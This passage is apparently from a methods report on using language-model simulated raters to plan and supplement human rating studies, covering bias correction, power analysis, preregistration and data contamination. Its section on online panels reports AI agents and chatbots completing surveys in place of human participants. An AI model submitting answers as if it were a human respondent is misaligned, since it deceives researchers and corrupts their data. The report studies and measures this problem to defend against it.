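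The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Most of the claims in a long answer may be true even when its conclusion is false, so someone who verifies several of the true ones can become more confident in the false conclusion.

A simulated rater that answers in a single call does no research, so it can't make this mistake. A pilot on such raters could make online research look unnecessary, or make an aid to research look better than it is. In the human study, half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without it.

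Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models, and Claude's drift towards its assigned beliefs in the debate experiments looks similar. But no one ran model judges through the 20-minute research task, so there is no simulated result to compare with the human one. The bias could be weaker or stronger in models, or triggered by different things.

The same team did try to make a model imitate its best human participants. Ten further people had worked without AI help, and two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. The team trained GPT-4o on records of these two people's investigations, then had it generate similar investigations for new questions. Its answers were no better than when the team asked it the questions directly, so copying the form of a good investigation was apparently not enough to reproduce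 its results.

Seeing the AI's answers also made people's accuracy more alike. The standard deviation was 12 points among the ten people who worked without AI, 4 among those who saw GPT-4's answers, and 6 among those who also had the list of questions. People who follow the same adviser get the same questions right and wrong. The estimate for the unaided group is rough because it comes from only ten people, but the drop is large enough that a team piloting with unaided raters can badly misjudge the spread among raters who have help. Here the error would be safe, because the team would recruit more people than it needed.

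## Can simulated ratings be combined with human ones without biasing the result?

Researchers can add simulated ratings to the data of a human study without biasing the result if people rate a random sample of the same items and the analysis removes the model's average error. The benefit is usually small because models predict individual people's answers poorly. Adding simulated ratings often helps only as much as recruiting a few percent more human raters.

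### Resembling people and correcting for the difference

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated answers as evidence about people. In heuristic validation, researchers compare a model with people on some tasks, find a good match, and then use the model alone on related tasks. In statistical calibration, they also collect human answers within the study, measure how much the model's answers differ, and correct the result for that difference.

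Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, Hullman and colleagues give two conditions under which simulated answers could simply replace human ones.

One condition is no training leakage. The model's training data must not include items of the kind the team wants to draw conclusions about, since memorised items would make the model look too accurate. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their training data, so a team would need a model with documented data or items written after the training cutoff. Alternatively, the team could list every item it cares about and test the model on a random sample of them. The match between simulated and human ratings on the sample is then a fair estimate for the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of it.

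The other condition is that the model's errors must not change the estimated quantity. A low error rate doesn't ensure this. Suppose people in the critique study score 70 percent without critiques and 74 percent with them, and the simulated marks match the human ones 90 percent of the time in both groups. Without critiques, half of the mismatches raise the score and half lower it, so the average stays at 70. With critiques, the mismatches raise the score on 7 percent of the marks and lower it on 3 percent, so the average is 78 instead of 74, and the simulated gain is 8 points instead of 4.

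Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues that shows the same problem. Labels that were 90 percent accurate produced a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. To confirm that a model's errors don't bias the result, a team would need the human answers that the model was meant to replace.

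### How the correction works

Suppose a company has 10,000 pairs of answers, each with one from its old chatbot and one from its new chatbot, and wants to know how often people prefer the new one. A simulated rater judges all 10,000 pairs and prefers the new chatbot in 62 percent. People judge a random 500 of the pairs and prefer it in 56 percent. On those same 500 pairs, the simulated rater prefers it in 63 percent, which is 7 points too high. The corrected estimate is 62 − 7, or 55 percent. In general:

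corrected mean = average simulated rating of all items + average of (human − simulated) on items rated by both

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a method machine learning researchers introduced in 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in the 1970s.

The estimate is unbiased because the model's average error enters it twice, with opposite signs. If the model rates items 7 points too high on average, the first part of the formula is 7 points too high and the second part is 7 points too low. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model is very inaccurate, as long as people rate a random sample of the items.

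Rearranging the same numbers as 56 − (63 − 62) = 55 shows where the extra precision comes from. The simulated rater chose the new chatbot slightly more often on the 500 pairs than on the full 10,000, which suggests that the random sample happened to favour the new chatbot, so the correction lowers the human result by one point.

If the simulated ratings have little to do with the human ones, however, this adjustment mostly adds noise. A better version multiplies it by a weight, λ:

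corrected mean = human average + λ × (simulated average on all items − simulated average on human-rated items)

With unlimited simulated ratings, the variance of this estimate is:

(H² − 2λrHS + λ²S²) ÷ n

Here *n* is the number of human ratings, *H* and *S* are the standard deviations of the human and simulated ratings, and *r* is the correlation between the human and simulated ratings of the same case. The variance is smallest when λ = rH ÷ S. The last two terms in the brackets then add up to −r²H², which leaves:

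H²(1 − r²) ÷ n

Without simulated ratings, the variance is H² ÷ n, so the correction multiplies it by 1 − r². The study is then as precise as one with n ÷ (1 − r²) human ratings alone.

The table shows how many ordinary human ratings are equivalent to 100 corrected ones, assuming that simulated ratings are unlimited and vary as much as the human ones.

| Correlation (r) | Weight fixed at 1 | Best weight |
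|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 63 | 104 |
| 0.48 | 96 | 130 |
| 0.85 | 333 | 360 |

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a weight of 1, the correction makes the estimate less precise whenever the correlation is below 0.5. The best weight λ avoids this loss. It also makes underdispersion harmless here, because it scales up simulated ratings that are spread too narrowly. The gain in precision then depends on whether the model gives higher ratings in the cases where people do.

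The number of simulated ratings rarely limits how much they help. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) calculate that at a correlation of about 0.77, 1,000 survey respondents are equivalent to 2,174 when combined with 10,000 predictions and 2,463 when combined with 100,000. Unlimited predictions would raise this only to 2,500.

### Which correlation counts

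The correlation of 0.85 that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported can't be used as *r* in this formula, because it compares the average effects of different experiments. Suppose a model predicts the average score in every condition of every experiment perfectly, but gives all raters in a condition the same score. Its correlation with the real effects across experiments is 1, but it can't predict which raters in a condition will do better than others, so *r* is zero and the correction doesn't help.

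The digital twins' average correlation of 0.20 with the people they simulate is closer to what the formula requires, and corresponds to a gain of 4 percent. The 0.479 that Furuhashi and colleagues reached would give about 30 percent, but the model required six earlier ratings from each student. For the critique study, the correction would reduce the number of raters needed per group from 393 to about 377 at a correlation of 0.2, about 302 at 0.48, and about 109 at 0.85.

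People's inconsistency limits how high the correlation between simulated and human ratings can go. Ahn and colleagues attributed 38.8 percent of the variance to inconsistency. At that level, even a model that predicted everyone's lasting opinions perfectly would make each human answer worth only about 2.6 answers collected without the model.

### How large the gains have been

Hullman and colleagues describe two applications with modest gains. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues added simulated answers to 100 human ones in two large surveys and gained up to 14 percent.

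Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two US surveys, predicting answers from facts such as age, education and occupation. Language models gained less than 3 percent on average for estimates of a mean. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier answers gained about 7 to 12 percent, but they need past data, which a new feedback task doesn't have. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of about 0.44 with real answers without any training examples, roughly what a trained statistical model achieved with 1,000.

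Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) report the largest gain, in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*. When they asked gpt-4o-mini directly for predictions, the answers were too similar to be useful. For example, it predicted that none of 1,003 defendants in a study of reoffending would be arrested again. They instead showed it two cases at a time, asked which was more likely to have the outcome, and counted how often it chose each case.

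They used this method in a trial of whether free access to scientific papers increases citations. The model read the abstracts of 1,248 papers and compared them on expected citations and on qualities such as creativity. In the best case, the gain was comparable to having nearly 50 percent more papers. Much of the useful information was in text that ordinary statistical methods can't easily use. AI answers are also text, so a model may be better at predicting which answers people will like than which people will be generous raters. This would help a study that samples many answers more than one in which everyone rates the same 20.

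### Correcting a treatment effect

The critique study measures the difference between two groups, so the team has to correct each group's average separately. Suppose the simulated raters score 80 percent without critiques and 88 percent with them, while people score 70 and 74. The simulated scores are 10 points too high without critiques and 14 points too high with them. Subtracting these errors gives the true gain of 4 points.

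If the team pools all its data and subtracts the average error of 12 points from both groups, it gets 68 and 76 percent. The gain is still 8 points, because subtracting the same number from both groups can't change the difference between them. Mozer proves that collecting more human ratings does not reduce this bias.

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) develops a family of such corrections for randomised experiments. The design, called a mixed-subjects trial, has human outcomes for some participants and model predictions for all of them. The estimated effect is unbiased even if the model exaggerates the effect or gets its direction wrong. The relevant correlation is between predictions and human outcomes within each group. It may differ between groups, for example if raters who see critiques behave less predictably, so some versions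 of the method use a separate weight for each group.

The team can also ask the model for two predictions per simulated person, one with critiques and one without. A simulated person who scores high without critiques will usually also score high with them, so taking the difference cancels much of the variation between people. The team then needs fewer simulated people, though each one requires two predictions instead of one.

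The guide to their software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), shows how a team might divide a budget of $5,000 if a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs 1 cent. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones instead of 1,000 people. This lowers the expected standard error from 0.0595 to 0.0431, which would take about 1,900 people without simulation.

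This example uses invented data in which the predictions correlate with the outcomes at about 0.64 and 0.77, far more strongly than the digital twins did. At a correlation of 0.2, adding predictions to the ratings from 970 people would give at most the precision of about 1,010 people, so the team would gain almost nothing over spending the whole budget on people.

The guide also shows why a team should choose its method before seeing the results. The true effect in the same invented data is 0.30. The human data alone give an estimate of 0.50, and the six corrected estimates range from 0.15 to 0.37. All the methods are valid, but a team that tries them all can pick the estimate it likes best.

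### A simpler way to use predictions in an experiment

Arbour and colleagues argue that randomised experiments need no new method. A team can use the model to predict each real participant's outcome and include the prediction in an ordinary regression, as it would include age or education. If the group with critiques happens to contain more people who were predicted to do well, the regression lowers the estimated gain. If the predictions are useless, their weight shrinks towards zero and the result is essentially the plain difference between the groups.

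They tested this on two experiments, with 600 people each, that measured whether people are more likely to choose organ donation or green energy when it is the default. GPT-5.4 predicted each participant's answers from a long profile of that person. The table also includes results from using digital twins without a correction, where each person's real answer is compared with their twin's predicted answer under the other condition.

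| | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in human data alone | 4.4 points | 24.7 points |
| Effect with uncorrected twins | −27.8 points | −19.6 points |
| Effect with predictions in a regression | 4.4 points | 24.7 points |
| Correlation within groups | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Reduction in variance from the regression | 2% | 14% |

The uncorrected twins reversed the direction of both effects. The regression left the estimates unchanged and made them slightly more precise. A correction with its weight fixed at 1 increased the variance by 36 percent in the organ donation experiment and 8 percent in the green energy one.

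People's own past behaviour can predict their responses much better than a language model does. In an experiment on an online platform, Arbour and colleagues reduced the variance by 1.3 percent using model predictions and by 15.5 percent using each user's earlier value of the same outcome. The critique study could get a similar benefit by having everyone first judge a few warm-up items without critiques. If raters differ as much as in the earlier example, five such items would improve precision as much as adding about 35 percent more raters.

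### Replacing people after an equivalence test

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* proposes a test that a model must pass before a team relies on its averages. The team first collects at least 500 pairs of human and simulated answers, with at least 50 per condition. It abandons the model if the bias is as large as the effect of interest, or if the simulated answers vary more than ten times as much as the human ones. Otherwise, it tests whether the simulated and human effects differ by less than a chosen margin.

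An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable for this, because a small study can easily fail to find a difference that exists. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the simulated and human effects differ too much, and the team has to show that the simulated effect is neither too far above the human one nor too far below it.

This proof requires a lot of human data. In one of the paper's worked examples, the effect is 6 percentage points, the margin is 2 points, and each condition has 100 people and 123 simulated answers. The paper reports that the model passes. But the variances it gives imply a standard error of about 3.9 points for the difference between the two effects. To pass, the observed difference would have to be at least 6.5 points below the 2-point margin, which is impossible even if the two effects are identical.

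With unlimited simulated answers, the team would still need about 1,700 people per condition for an 80 percent chance of passing the test when the effects are the same. Measuring the 6-point effect directly would take about 175. The test could therefore be worthwhile only if the team reuses the model in many later studies, which would mean assuming that the simulated and human effects also match in those studies.

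### What the correction can't repair

The correction removes the model's error on the items in the study, but it can't make those items representative. In the earlier example, a team kept the 20 items with the largest simulated gains. Critiques helped people by 12 points on those items and by 4 points on all 200. The corrected estimate would be close to 12, and its narrower confidence interval would make it look more trustworthy.

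The combined result can also be biased if people rate only the items on which the simulated raters disagree, because the model's error on those items may differ from its error on the rest. A team can still send people more of the difficult items if it selects items at random with known probabilities and weights the results accordingly.

The correction also can't fix misread instructions, because it treats human ratings as the truth. In the example where 40 percent of raters missed a rule, this made critiques look 3 points more helpful than they were. Even if every simulated rater had followed the rule, the correction would have moved their result towards the inflated human one.

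The simulated and human raters must also represent the same population. Wei and Zhu warn that the model's errors may not cancel if the two groups differ, and that the method doesn't correct for people who decline to take part. Mozer adds that a provider may update its model without notice. A team that measures the error on one version and generates the remaining ratings with another may subtract the wrong amount.

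Simulated ratings don't remove the limits of a small human sample. With 20 raters per group, the standard error of the gain in the critique study is 6.3 points. At a correlation of 0.2, the correction reduces it only to 6.2, however many raters the team simulates. The team may also struggle to tell in advance whether the method is worthwhile. Van Loon and Kanopka suggest estimating the correlation in a human pilot, and use 100 people in their example. If the true correlation is 0.2, a pilot of that size will typically give an estimate between 0 and 0.38, which implies a benefit of between 0 and 17 percent.

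Hullman and colleagues ask whether a team with enough human data to estimate the model's bias reliably would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. They think the extra work of adding simulated ratings is easier to justify when precision matters a great deal and budgets are tight, as in research on health interventions. A study that pays doctors to check medical answers could also qualify, because even a 4 percent saving might be many times the cost of the simulation.

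## Which design safeguards keep the pilot's errors out of the human study?

A team can keep most of a simulated pilot's errors out of its human study by using the pilot to look for problems and taking the study's numbers from other sources. The sample size should depend on the smallest gain worth having and on how much people's scores vary, and some items should reach people without being screened by a model. In the critique study, these safeguards require about 45 people beyond the 786 raters it already needs.

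| Safeguard | What it protects | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for the smallest effect of interest | Sample size, decision to run | Often far more raters than the simulated gain implies | Statistics |
| Standard deviation and baseline from a human pilot | Sample size | About 40 people | Statistics |
| Recalculating the sample size part-way | Sample size | A reserve in the budget | Statistics |
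| A grid of effects and standard deviations | Sample size, decision to run | An hour's work | Statistics |
| Items that no model has screened | Items | Some items that turn out too easy or too hard | Statistics |
| Think-aloud sessions | Wording | About 5 people | Long use in surveys |
| Several models, with prompts fixed in advance | Items, decision to run | More simulated runs | Tests on surveys and data labelling |
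| Registering and disclosing every run | All four, by making errors visible | Record-keeping | Little direct testing |

### Setting the number of raters

The smallest effect of interest depends on what else the team could do with the money. Suppose two more ratings of an answer cost 60 cents, and taking the majority of the three raises accuracy by 6 points. A critique costs 40 cents, including the rater's extra reading time. For an average of 40 cents per answer, the team could instead buy the two extra ratings for two thirds of its answers and raise overall accuracy by 4 points. Critiques are therefore worth using only if they add at least 4 points, so the team puts 4 points into the formula.

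The team should write this number down before running any simulation, because a study that can only detect 8 points looks adequate to someone who has just seen a simulated gain of 8. The team can also use the number to interpret a disappointing result. With 393 raters per group, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the estimate, so if the study finds a gain of 1 point, the team can rule out a gain of 4 and stop paying for critiques.

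Researchers should estimate the standard deviation and the accuracy of unaided raters from a small human pilot. Models are poor at predicting even which questions people disagree on most. When Bafna and colleagues ranked their 22 new survey questions by variance, the simulated ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the human one, while rankings from two random halves of the human sample typically had a correlation of 0.92. Training the model on an earlier wave of the survey raised its correlation to 0.44, but the model still underestimated the variance.

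About half of all human pilots will also underestimate the standard deviation. A team that must fix its sample size in advance can add 11 percent to the standard deviation from a 40-person pilot. If scores are bell-shaped, the adjusted estimate will be at least as large as the true value about 80 percent of the time. This adjustment requires about a quarter more raters.

A team that can extend its recruitment has a cheaper option, called blinded sample-size re-estimation, which comes from clinical trials. When half of the raters have finished, someone calculates the standard deviation of all their scores together, without knowing who saw critiques, and puts it into the formula with the original 4 points. For two equal groups:

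pooled variance = variance within the groups + gain² ÷ 4

With a standard deviation of 20 and a gain of 4, the pooled variance is 404 and the pooled standard deviation is 20.1. Even a gain of 8 would raise it only to 20.4. The team therefore learns almost nothing from the pooled figure about whether critiques work, and using it leaves the false positive rate at practically 5 percent. If the team instead tested the difference for significance halfway and again at the end, critiques that have no effect would appear to have one about 8 percent of the time.

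Suppose the team planned for the correct gain of 4 points but used the simulated standard deviation of 14, and so aimed for 193 raters per group. Recalculating the sample size halfway through would raise the target to about 397 and restore the intended power. But if the team had also planned for the simulated gain of 8 points, recalculating would raise the target only from 49 to about 100, because the formula would still use the inflated gain.

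Before spending any money, the team can also calculate power for a grid of plausible values instead of the single pair the simulation produced. The table shows the results for a team that can afford 200 raters per group.

| True gain | Power if SD is 14 | Power if SD is 20 | Power if SD is 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 30% | 17% | 13% |
| 4 points | 82% | 52% | 38% |
| 8 points | Over 99% | 98% | 92% |

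The study is almost certain to succeed under the simulated values, a gain of 8 points and a standard deviation of 14, but has about a 52 percent chance under the true values. At a standard deviation of 20, gains of 2 to 8 points correspond to standardised effects of 0.1 to 0.4, which covers most of the political science experiments Liu and Yamamoto collected. A team that sees this grid can seek more funding, reduce the noise with warm-up items, or postpone the study.

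### Leaving some items unscreened

To find out whether screening with simulated raters changed the study, the team needs a comparison set that they didn't screen. Suppose the team has 200 candidate AI answers. It sets aside 100 at random, then uses simulated raters to choose 20 of the other 100. Each human rater judges 10 answers from each set. If people without critiques are right more often on one set, screening probably changed how hard the answers are to judge. If critiques help more on one set, screening probably changed the measured effect of critiques.

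This comparison detects only large distortions. In the earlier example, choosing the items with the largest simulated gains raised the human gain from 4 points to 12. If gains vary between items with a standard deviation of 15 points, that 8-point difference between the two sets would be statistically significant in only about half of studies with 393 raters per group, mainly because the screened set has just 20 items.

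The unscreened set is more valuable as the source of the main result because its average gain is an unbiased estimate of the average gain across all 200 candidates, however badly the model chose the other set.

If the team already knows which of the 200 answers are correct, it doesn't need to discard any. Each rater can judge 20 answers drawn at random from all 200. The team records which answers the model would have dropped and compares them with the rest afterwards.

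The team could still use the model to balance the sets by sorting the pool into five equal bands of simulated difficulty and giving each rater four items from each band. Every item keeps the same chance of selection, so a bad sort can't bias the average. An accurate sort gives raters sets of more similar difficulty, which removes some noise.

### Think-aloud sessions after the simulated round

After fixing the flaws found with simulated raters, the team tests the new instructions on about five people. Each person thinks aloud while working through a few items, and a researcher listens without explaining anything. One item should have a correct conclusion and a false detail, because raters could easily miss the rule about such answers. At the end, each person explains that rule in their own words.

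Each person can read the instructions for the first time only once, so it makes sense to run the simulated round first and save human readers for the flaws that a model can't find. If someone misreads a rule, the team rewrites it and recruits five new people.

### How far results move with the choice of model and prompt

Two careful teams can simulate the same study and get opposite results, because each has to choose a model, a temperature, a persona prompt and a format. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such choices matter by simulating 85 people in 252 different ways. These people had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans.

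Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With one GPT-3.5 setup, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed it from 0.24 to −0.18.

Human data from so few people are noisy too. When Cummins split the real sample into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the typical simulation was off by 0.26. But in 99.7 percent of the splits, at least one simulation came closer to one human half than the other human half did. A researcher who tries enough settings will therefore almost always find one that looks better than real data.

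Larger studies have the same problem. Cummins also repeated a well-known simulation of US voters using 66 different setups. In the original, the pattern of associations between survey answers correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. In the usable new versions, that correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull estimates towards it, and found effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models that happen to agree and present their agreement as a robustness check. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, found that rearranging the same information in a prompt could change estimates of public opinion by 10 percentage points or more.

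If reasonable setups for the critique study gave gains from 2 to 12 points, the formula would give sample sizes from 1,570 down to 44 raters per group. A team with money for 100 per group might, without meaning to mislead anyone, keep adjusting its prompt until the simulated gain reached 8 points.

It is better to choose several models and prompts in advance, run all of them, and include the full range of results in the power analysis grid. If the results differ across models, the team knows that the simulation can't answer the question. Similar results may still reflect a shared error, since models often resemble one another more than they resemble people. Averaging the results may help, as the average correlation across Cummins's setups was 0.21, close to the human figure, but that is a single case.

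Choosing the setup that best matches a small human sample is unreliable. Cummins picked the setup that matched half of the 85 people with an error of 0.003, but it missed the other half's correlation by 0.38. The same procedure worked much better in the voter study, which had 500 people.

A stricter rule is to confirm the result on a model that hasn't been released yet, so that no one can tune a prompt to it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for research in which models label data. The researcher finishes the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs it on the first one released.

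Thomas and colleagues tested this rule on two tasks with no real effect, one of which was to find AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. When a setup produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 73.9 percent of cases for the peer reviews and 72.7 percent for the other task. In a preregistered test on a newly released model, six of seven false effects disappeared. They did not test the rule on simulated raters. It could protect a simulated pilot from results that come from tuning the setup, but not from errors that successive models share, such as too little variation in their responses.

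### Registering and disclosing every simulated run

Readers of a human study can't tell how much simulation came before it unless the team reports this. A gain found in the only design a team tried should be interpreted differently from a gain found in the best of 40 simulated designs.

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template with fields for how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends publishing a summary of the other models, prompts and settings that researchers explored.

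The main reporting checklist for behavioural research, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, is less demanding. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues agreed on its 14 items in a two-round survey of experts. The items cover the exact model version, the prompts, the settings and any human validation, but not abandoned prompts or models. Comparison with other models is optional because it didn't get the required two thirds of the votes. A team can therefore follow the whole checklist and still leave out runs with inconvenient results.

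The team should also register the simulation's predictions for the human study. Bafna and colleagues did this in July 2026, before anyone had answered their new survey, and could then score every prediction. Registering predictions takes almost no effort and prevents a team from remembering only the ones that came true.

Disclosure alone doesn't recover good designs that the team dropped after a simulation. A team with 40 ideas and money for five human studies could test the four ideas that rank highest in the simulation and one chosen at random from the other 36. Over several rounds, the random choices would show how often ideas that work are screened out by the simulation.

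### The Alternative Annotator Test

A team might consider its simulated raters good enough for a power analysis if they pass a formal test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents the best-known one, which measures whether a model can adequately replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

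The test leaves out one person at a time and compares the model's label and that person's label for each item with the remaining people's labels. It then calculates the share of items on which the model is at least as close to the remaining people as the left-out person is, and the share on which the left-out person is at least as close as the model. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people. At least one model passed in nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used.

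A model can pass this test even if its simulated raters never disagree. Suppose that on every item 70 percent of human raters would give the same mark, and the model always gives that mark. With three human raters, the model would be at least as close to the other two as the left-out rater is on about 97 percent of items. The left-out rater would be at least as close to them as the model is on about 85 percent. With 100 items, the model would usually pass. But the standard deviation across its simulated raters would be zero, so the formula would put the number of human raters needed at zero.

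In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people on Prolific judged 900 AI responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.583 for agreement with the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.320 for agreement with the average of the others. A model that rates near the average has an advantage on this measure when people disagree widely, which is also when a realistic spread of ratings matters most for choosing the sample size.

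The test also doesn't compare experimental conditions, so a model could pass both with and without critiques and still mispredict the gain from critiques. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that this test and other criteria can give different results about whether the same model is reliable. Passing is a reasonable argument for using a model to label data when only the typical human answer matters.

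### When paid raters use AI themselves

Even a pilot with human raters may contain answers from a language model, because paid raters can ask a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes partial use, such as help with wording, from full delegation, in which an AI agent completes the study.

The largest measurement of such use, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026), matched ChatGPT histories donated by weekly users to their 712,930 submissions on a research platform. It found AI assistance in only 1 percent of the submissions, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the cases. Half of the assisted submissions involved a limited set of possible answers, which the platform's detector doesn't cover. The right-or-wrong marks in the critique study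 are limited in the same way.

Surveys with written answers have found more. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged 8 percent of about 50 participants on Prolific but 83.7 percent of about 50 on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for online work. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 people on Prolific and found that about 9 percent had submitted text they probably hadn't typed. These people scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest.

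Full delegation to AI agents seems rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in at most 1 percent of cases, except on MTurk, where the figure was 11 to 16 percent. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to collaborate on the study, objected that its claims can't be verified because outside researchers have no access to the tool. Prolific says its checks for AI agents are available for studies set up in Qualtrics, a survey platform.

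Suppose 9 percent of the raters in the critique study ask a chatbot about every item and score about 95 percent with or without critiques. The average gain from critiques shrinks from 4 points to 3.6, so the team needs about 486 raters per group instead of 393. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* reports consistent results from simulated power analyses, in which undetected AI use reduced effects by 10 percent and raised the required sample by up to 30 percent.

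The human pilot would still be far more useful than the simulated one if 9 percent of its raters used a chatbot. On average, it would show a baseline of about 72 percent instead of 70, and a standard deviation of 20.4 instead of 20. If 84 percent of the raters used a chatbot, the baseline would be 91 percent, and the team would be paying people for mostly simulated ratings.

The simplest precaution is to ask people not to use AI. The persuasion study *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* warned participants that it would exclude anyone who used AI or searched the web. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI and flagged none for using it, compared with 8 percent without the request. That difference was not statistically significant, but some AI agents also completed the survey less often when it included a request. In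 February 2026, Claude's browser agent completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but in none of 30 when the survey asked for human answers. Completions by Perplexity's agent fell from 21 to 7.

Xu and Malkin also recommend recording when people copy or paste text and asking at the end whether they used AI. They advise against blocking paste, because when they blocked it on MTurk, 29 percent of the responses were low quality. If raters only click, copying the item's text may be the only visible sign of AI use. Asking them to type which claim is false for two or three items would give the team more to check.

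Platforms offer their own detectors. Prolific reports a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent for its detector. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 5 of 786 honest raters. The team should set its exclusion rules beforehand and apply them equally to both groups, whatever checks it uses.

### When expert raters are scarce

If a study needs doctors and the team can recruit only 60, it can't use 40 of them for a separate pilot. Teams are most tempted to rely on simulated doctors in this situation, even though medical exam questions are among those for which models have been worst at predicting difficulty.

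The team can instead treat the first 20 doctors in the main study as the pilot. It recalculates the sample size from their pooled scores and keeps their data, so the pilot doesn't use up any doctors. This works only if the instructions and items stay the same, so the team should first test the wording on one or two doctors, and on medical students or nurses, who are easier to find. Students and nurses can reveal a confusing rule, though their accuracy can't substitute for the doctors'.

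With so few raters, it also helps if each doctor judges half of the answers with critiques and half without, because lasting differences between doctors then cancel out. If doctors' scores vary the way other raters' do in the earlier example, and critiques help all of them equally, 60 doctors who each judge 80 answers would give about 80 percent power to detect a gain of 4 points, compared with about 14 percent for two separate groups of 30. However, the session would be four times as long, and seeing critiques may change how a doctor checks later answers without them.

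### A protocol for the critique study

The team has 200 candidate answers, knows which are correct, and can afford up to 500 raters per group.

| Stage | People | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the goal | None | Record the smallest gain of interest, 4 points, before simulating anything |
| 2. Simulated round with three models and fixed prompts | None | Change the wording or remove an item only if a team member confirms the flaw. Continue even if the simulated gain is zero |
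| 3. Think-aloud sessions | 5 | If anyone misreads a rule, rewrite it and repeat with 5 new people |
| 4. Human pilot without critiques, on the real platform | 40 | If more than 4 people misstate the rule afterwards, rewrite it and repeat. If average accuracy is above 90%, find harder answers |
| 5. Power calculation | None | Go ahead if the pilot's standard deviation is at most 22.5 points |
| 6. Registration | None | Register the analysis, the exclusion rules, every simulated run and the simulated predictions |
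| 7. First part of the main study | 200 per group | Recalculate the sample size from the pooled standard deviation. Don't go below the original target or above 500 |
| 8. Rest of the main study | 193 to 300 more per group | Test the gain once, at the end |

In stages 4, 7 and 8, each rater judges 20 answers drawn at random from the pool. If the pilot's standard deviation is 20, the original target is 393 raters per group. The team should recruit about 437 per group if it expects to lose a tenth of them because they use AI or drop out.

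The 90 percent limit in stage 4 is a judgement about how much room critiques need. At that level, critiques would have to prevent 40 percent of the remaining mistakes to add 4 points. The stage 5 limit of 22.5 on the standard deviation follows from the budget, because a larger value would require more than 500 raters per group.

The protocol gives 80 percent power to detect the average gain on these 200 answers. If the team wants to generalise to similar answers, and gains vary between items as in the earlier example, the power is about 61 percent. Using 500 raters per group and 500 answers would raise it to about 80 percent, so a team with money left over should prepare more answers as well as hire more raters.

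After the study, the team compares the human gain with the simulated predictions it registered. It also compares the items the model would have dropped with those it would have kept. One study is too little evidence to judge the model's reliability, but after five or ten, the team would have its own record of how far simulated gains differ from human ones on this kind of task.
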